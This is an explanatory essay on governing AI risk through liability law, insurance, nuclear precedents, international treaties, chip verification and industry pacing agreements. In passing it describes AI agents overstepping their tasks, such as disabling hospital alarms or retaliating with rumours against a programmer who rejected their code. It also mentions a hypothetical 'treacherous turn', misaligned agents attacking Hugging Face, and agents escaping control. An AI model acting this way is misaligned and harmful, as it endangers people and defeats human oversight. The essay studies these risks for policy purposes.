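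American courts are now handling more serious cases. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used heavily. In 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The company and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were at fault. The family of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release a model before Google's. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

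Under the usual rules of negligence, a developer may owe nothing if its badly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, because the loss is only financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if people did them. He would also let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, so victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside the company.

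The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data without proving negligence. A judge must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

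The directive doesn't cover a business that loses money because an agent negotiated a bad contract. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove under national law, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Harm larger than the company

All of this assumes the company can pay. Suppose a developer's work has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that.

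Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will take too little care and will also enter businesses it should stay out of. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here because it lets a company avoid liability altogether by being careful. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of harm, and could adopt any of three safety programmes. The table adds up the costs in millions of dollars.

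| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Company's expected total under strict liability | Expected total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company picks the basic one. If the law instead treats the company as negligent unless it has at least the advanced programme, the company adopts that programme, because paying $50 million and owing nothing is better than paying $60 million. If the court demands the comprehensive programme, however, the company does better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, unless it has more than $30 billion in assets. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both of the stronger programmes, but on his own figures it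 secures only the advanced one.

Governments could require companies to own a minimum amount of assets before they do dangerous work. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that this may exclude companies that ought to take part. A chemical firm might be willing to pay for the $100,000 of harm it can expect to cause but lack the $2 million that a bad accident would cost. A rule that AI developers must own $1 trillion in assets would exclude nearly all of them.

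### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. Suppose an agent repairing a computer network switches off a hospital's alarms for an hour because they are in its way. The same tendency in a more powerful system might cause a catastrophe that no company could pay for. But the hospital can sue now, and Weil would add punitive damages to cover the larger risk the company took.

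In the trillion-dollar example, the company bears $5 million of the $100 million in expected harm, which leaves $95 million. If its systems cause ten such incidents a year on average, punitive damages of $9.5 million for each would make up the difference.

To set the right damages, a court would have to know the chance of disaster. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the damages should be ten times as large. American law also makes such awards difficult. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If each incident did $500,000 of damage, a $9.5 million award would be 19 times the compensation. Weil thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation.

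Companies might also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely. For example, a developer could stop its agents from touching hospital alarms but not fix their general disregard for obstacles. Weil would therefore tie punitive damages to how much preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability fails if no near misses come before the disaster. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to rebel (a "treacherous turn") would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand.

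### What insurers can do

A government could require developers to buy insurance. Developers would then pay every year for the risk of a distant disaster, and insurers would have a reason to inspect them. But insurance can also make people careless because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Shavell shows that compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Suppose an electricity company with $200 million in assets has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, good training doesn't lower the premium. The company's own $200 million is no longer at risk either, so it may train its operators less than it would without insurance.

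Evidence on whether insurance makes people more careful is mixed. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied underground fuel tanks in the American Midwest, where one state replaced a government clean-up fund with private insurance priced by risk. They estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that car insurance increased road deaths in the United States. One likely reason is that insurers could check the age and type of a fuel tank but couldn't watch how people drove. Much of an AI company's safety work would also be hard for an insurer to observe.

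Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers might help with rare catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders. Insurance adds little when a product often annoys or injures its customers, because the company loses business anyway. Rare catastrophes don't create that pressure, and overconfident founders may ignore them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although it didn't fund the research.

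However, insurers can't cover the largest disasters. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Added to the company's own $50 billion in the trillion-dollar example, this would raise the expected payment to $7 million a year, still far below $100 million. All American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in reserves, little more than this one disaster would cost.

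Trout suggests that the government insure what private insurers can't and charge developers a premium based on the risk. In the example, the premium would be the missing $93 million a year. It would work much like a tax and wouldn't depend on near misses, but the government would need to estimate the risk. If the chance were 1 in 100, the same cover would cost $9.3 billion a year.

The existing insurance market offers much less. Insurance brokers expect ordinary business policies to pay for most AI losses seen so far, such as those from invented information or copyright claims. But few policies mention AI, and insurers are adding exclusions for it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in 2025. The same year, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform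 badly. Almost all policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the ways an AI catastrophe might occur.

### The nuclear precedent

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which combined private insurance with government coverage and capped the industry's liability. According to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020), the cap was $560 million until 1982.

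Nuclear plant operators now provide most of the cover themselves. Each buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. Victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for the rest.

Because nuclear operators share the bill for an accident, each has a reason to care how its rivals run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives them ratings that affect what operators pay for some of their insurance. This suggests that competitors will inspect one another if they all suffer from one company's mistake. But it isn't good evidence that insurance made reactors safer, because the federal regulator also tightened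 its rules after 1979, and operators feared another accident would turn the public against all of them.

The limit also weakens the incentive to be careful. If an accident cost $100 billion, the industry would pay about 16% of it. Congress accepted this because it wanted private companies to build reactors. A government that thought AI companies were already moving too fast would have less reason to offer them the same protection.

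A reactor is also easier to insure than an AI model. Investigators can measure radiation and usually know which plant it came from. With AI, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an incident and how much cover incidents of different severity should have.

Trout would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. Competing insurers might lower their standards to win customers, as the credit rating agencies did. He would also stop developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, because that puts no outsider's money at risk. The danger of joint ownership, as Ogilvie's guilds illustrate, is that the owners could set safety requirements that new competitors couldn't afford, whether or not the requirements made anyone safer.

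### Harm from many agents

Insurance and liability both require establishing who caused the harm. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer skipped a test and its model later hurt someone, the victim must show that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back.

Liability is harder to assign when many agents are involved. Suppose a hospital's booking system fails above 1,000 requests a minute, and agents from ten companies send 200 per company. If any one company's agents had sent nothing, the system would still have received 1,800 and failed. Each company can argue that its agents made no difference and that 200 requests were reasonable.

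Courts can deal with parts of this problem. They can let the victim collect everything from one wrongdoer, who then has to recover shares from the others. In a California case, women had been harmed by a drug their mothers had taken, but they couldn't tell which company had made the pills. In 1980, the state's highest court let them sue several of the drug's makers, each liable according to its share of the market. A similar rule could divide the hospital's loss according to each company's share of the requests. A company that halved its requests would then pay about half as much, although that cut alone wouldn't have saved the system. But the hospital would need reliable records of who sent what, and under negligence law it would still have to show that someone was careless.

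Holding several companies liable for the same harm does little to cover the damage from the largest disasters. Weil estimates that it would increase the money available less than tenfold.

### Pomeranians and wolves

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, propose sorting AI agents the way the law sorts dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether anybody is answerable for them. The table uses Weinstock's examples from the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*.

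| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is answerable | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| Nobody is answerable | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

AI agents can be compared to animals. The owner of a Pomeranian pays for its bites, and the owner of a pit bull should also face stricter rules. Foxes have no owner but are mostly a nuisance. Wolves are harder to govern because they are dangerous and have no owner. Weinstock expects some AI agents to be like wolves, because thousands of agents may give one another tasks until nobody can trace an act to a person. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the researchers want governments to keep such agents away from anything dangerous.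 Weinstock also suggests digital dog tags that identify an agent's owner and permissions, much like Hadfield's register.

The comparison is a helpful reminder that one rule won't suit every agent, but its categories partly depend on the law. A person who keeps a wolf in the garden is usually liable if it escapes and bites someone. Harvard Magazine describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf problem, but people soon knew that the agents were OpenAI's, which made them more like an escaped pet wolf than a wild one. If the company that releases an agent remained liable for whatever the agent does, and for any agents it creates, fewer agents would be like wild wolves, with nobody liable for the harm they do.

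Some owners would still be impossible to find. Weinstock suggests that an insurance pool funded by the industry could pay their victims, as some American states do for people hit by uninsured drivers. But the pool wouldn't make the missing owners more careful, and responsible companies would be paying for irresponsible ones.

Other defendants are easy to find but may not have to pay. Weil notes that a court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country, and that developers could move abroad to escape strict rules. Governments can often claim immunity when their AI systems cause harm. Even if a government waives its immunity, Weil expects damages to have little effect, because officials respond more to political pressure than to bills paid by taxpayers.

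## Can rival states and companies bind themselves to restraint?

If the United States and China promised each other to develop AI more slowly, no court could hold them to it, so the promise would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government would do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

In theory, the threat of a bad record was enough to make merchants obey the law merchant's judge, even though he couldn't force them to pay. The political scientist Robert Keohane made a similar argument about governments in *After Hegemony* (1984). In his account, treaties and international organisations help mainly by supplying information. They let governments see what others are doing, make the next agreement easier to negotiate and give each government a reputation to protect. A country that breaks a fishing agreement may then struggle to get a trade agreement. Reputation works best when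 governments give up little by keeping their promises. A government that expected AI to decide the next war might accept a bad reputation to win it.

### Few members or small gains

The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that self-enforcing environmental treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. A simple model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) helps explain why. A country that shows restraint loses c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of d. If z countries show restraint, each of them gets dz − c and each of the others gets dz. Because c is larger than d, no country would show restraint alone. The table applies the model to two problems in a world of ten countries.

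| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint to the country (c) | 4 | 19 |
| Benefit to every country (d) | 3 | 2 |
| Countries that sign | 2 | 10 |
| Total gain from the treaty | 52 | 10 |
| Total gain if all ten signed | 260 | 10 |

In problem A, a treaty with two members gives each a payoff of 2. If one left, the other would lose 1 by continuing alone, so it would stop too and the leaver would get nothing. Both therefore stay. With three members, each would get 5, but a country that left would get 6, because the remaining two would still gain by continuing. The treaty therefore has only two members, and the other eight countries benefit without contributing.

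In problem B, all ten countries sign and get 1 each. If one left, the other nine would lose 1 each by continuing, so they would stop too. Each country stays because it believes the others would abandon the treaty if it left, and that threat is believable only because the treaty is worth so little.

More generally, the number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d, and the total gain from full cooperation among N countries is N(dN − c). A higher cost c or a lower benefit d increases the number of members but reduces the gain from full cooperation. Treaties therefore tend to be either narrow and deep or broad and shallow.

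Some scholars are more optimistic because governments usually keep the treaties they sign. Barrett describes a dispute over why they do. Abram and Antonia Chayes credit a norm of compliance, while George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom think governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. International law may oblige governments to keep treaties but not to sign them. In Barrett's own model, treaties on large problems attract few members, even though the model assumes that every member complies perfectly.

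This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, since only a few countries can train the most capable models. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation. If one cheats for 20 rounds, the other stops cooperating for 20 rounds while the cheater shows restraint, and then both cooperate again.

This punishment seems unlikely to work for AI. A country that had secretly trained models for a year would have to hold back while its rival caught up, but it might already be strong enough to refuse. The repeated-game model also assumes that each country can see what the other is doing and that the game never ends. A government that hoped to win a permanent lead would care much less about future rounds.

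### Three records

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members, and *Earth stewardship* attributes the treaty's success partly to this threat. The table suggests how such a threat can work. In problem A, a country gains 1 by staying out of a treaty that already has two or more members. If outsiders lose 2 from trade restrictions, all ten countries do better by joining, and the total gain rises from 52 to 260. Once all ten have joined, no country faces the restrictions.

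The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem than most. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that companies had reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, scientists largely agreed about the danger, and most countries expected to gain more than they spent. Barrett thinks every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The treaty mainly had to attract poorer countries and stop factories from moving to countries outside it. He notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to deter countries from staying out.

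Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to produce, so inspectors can compare a country's stocks with its records. They can still miss material that a country never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while subject to these inspections, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors also can't force a country to stay in the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

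The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers kept their weapons, so its strictest inspections apply to weaker countries. An AI agreement would have to begin with the strongest. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1987, when they agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to inspect each other's missile sites, though that treaty ended in 2019.

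The World Trade Organization came closest to having a real court. A country that won a case could impose tariffs on the loser if the loser didn't comply, and either side could appeal to a standing body of seven judges. But every member had to consent to each judge's appointment. The United States objected to how the judges were interpreting the rules and blocked new appointments. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it, unless the two sides have agreed on another way to settle the appeal.

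The WTO's court could restrain a powerful member only while that member let it operate. An international court for AI would have the same weakness if the United States or China could block the appointment of its judges, and neither is likely to join a court whose judges it can't influence.

### Counting chips

AI is most like nuclear weapons in that both depend on scarce equipment. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier, so that inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and check that none is missing.

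They could also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. A data centre that declares 100,000 chips, each needing 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, should draw about 150 megawatts. If it draws 180 megawatts, it may have 20,000 undeclared chips.

Finding a site that a government has kept secret is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspections, cameras and information from the companies that supply data centres. It also borrows the IAEA practice of checking a building's design, which could reveal hidden rooms. Developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes searches for large ones less useful. Whistleblowers could still report such a project, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its owner.

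Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A company that claimed to be spending $1 billion on weather simulations would look suspicious, but smaller lies would be harder to spot. Finished models are even harder to control than chips, because a spy can copy one and run it elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a data centre secure enough to prevent chip theft may not be able to protect a model.

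Detection deters cheating only if the cheater loses something when caught. Losing access to chips could be that penalty, as trade restrictions were under the Montreal Protocol. If a secret project is worth 100 to a government, and getting caught would cut it off from foreign chips worth 150, the threat works if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. If the country's own factories could replace most of those chips, the government might lose only 60, and even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

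### Companies that want to slow down together

Courts have authority over companies, so rival developers could in principle sign a contract to slow down and sue anyone who broke it. But Barrett notes that this works only where the law allows the firms to cooperate.

Employees of AI companies called for slower AI development in an open letter in July 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents might do together. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce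 the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to verify them.

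Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

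A company has a reason to want an agreement with its rival. If it alone spends three extra months testing a model, it might lose $1 billion of business to the rival. If both wait, each might lose $100 million. A company that thinks the tests are worth $500 million will therefore wait only if it expects its rival to wait too. The outside evaluators could help by confirming that the rival is waiting.

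If rival companies agreed to slow down by three months, customers would wait that much longer for a better product, and preventing such agreements is one of the main purposes of competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing protections for joint research would only partly cover it. Outsiders may struggle to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, because in both cases rivals agree to offer customers less than they could.

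The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together, because the two could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to a few large companies writing the rules.

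Others think safety work needs no antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that competition law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist likewise saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

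The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. In 2014, the American competition authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably warn its rivals that a certain training method had produced deceptive agents. Slowing AI development would require agreements on its pace or on the timing of releases, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may make them.

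Companies already face some legal risk from talking about a slowdown in public. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Publicly supporting the same idea doesn't prove that the companies made an agreement, but the case may make them reluctant to discuss one.

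A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid much of this problem, because companies that obeyed it wouldn't need to agree with one another. Amodei moved toward this approach in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators, a slower pace and "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the slowdown. A law would answer part of this objection, because legislators could decide how much delay the public should accept.

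Amodei also relies on competition to spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When people take a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This needs no agreement between rivals, but Amodei admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that spreading these practices isn't worth the speedup, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

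### The United States and China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official American and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match in substance, although the Chinese one calls the talks an AI dialogue. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

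On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China objected. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

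The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

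The incident channel is the easiest of these to sustain. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, both governments would gain if Washington quickly told Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. The channel would supply the kind of information Keohane had in mind, and neither country would have to give up anything to use it. A government might still keep quiet about an incident that embarrassed it.

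The military promise may also hold, but perhaps because neither government wants to give machines control of its wars anyway. Counting chips wouldn't show whether an officer had approved a strike or merely watched a computer order one. Nothing announced by 20 November included inspections or penalties for broken promises, and neither country had publicly agreed to slow its development of AI.

A stricter agreement could offer China more chips in return for inspections, much as joining the Montreal Protocol gave countries access to trade. So far, the United States has used chip limits to preserve its lead, so China has little reason to expect those limits to end if it shows restraint. The offer would also lose value as China made better chips of its own. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, but he said China was ordering few of the American chips it was still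 allowed to buy.
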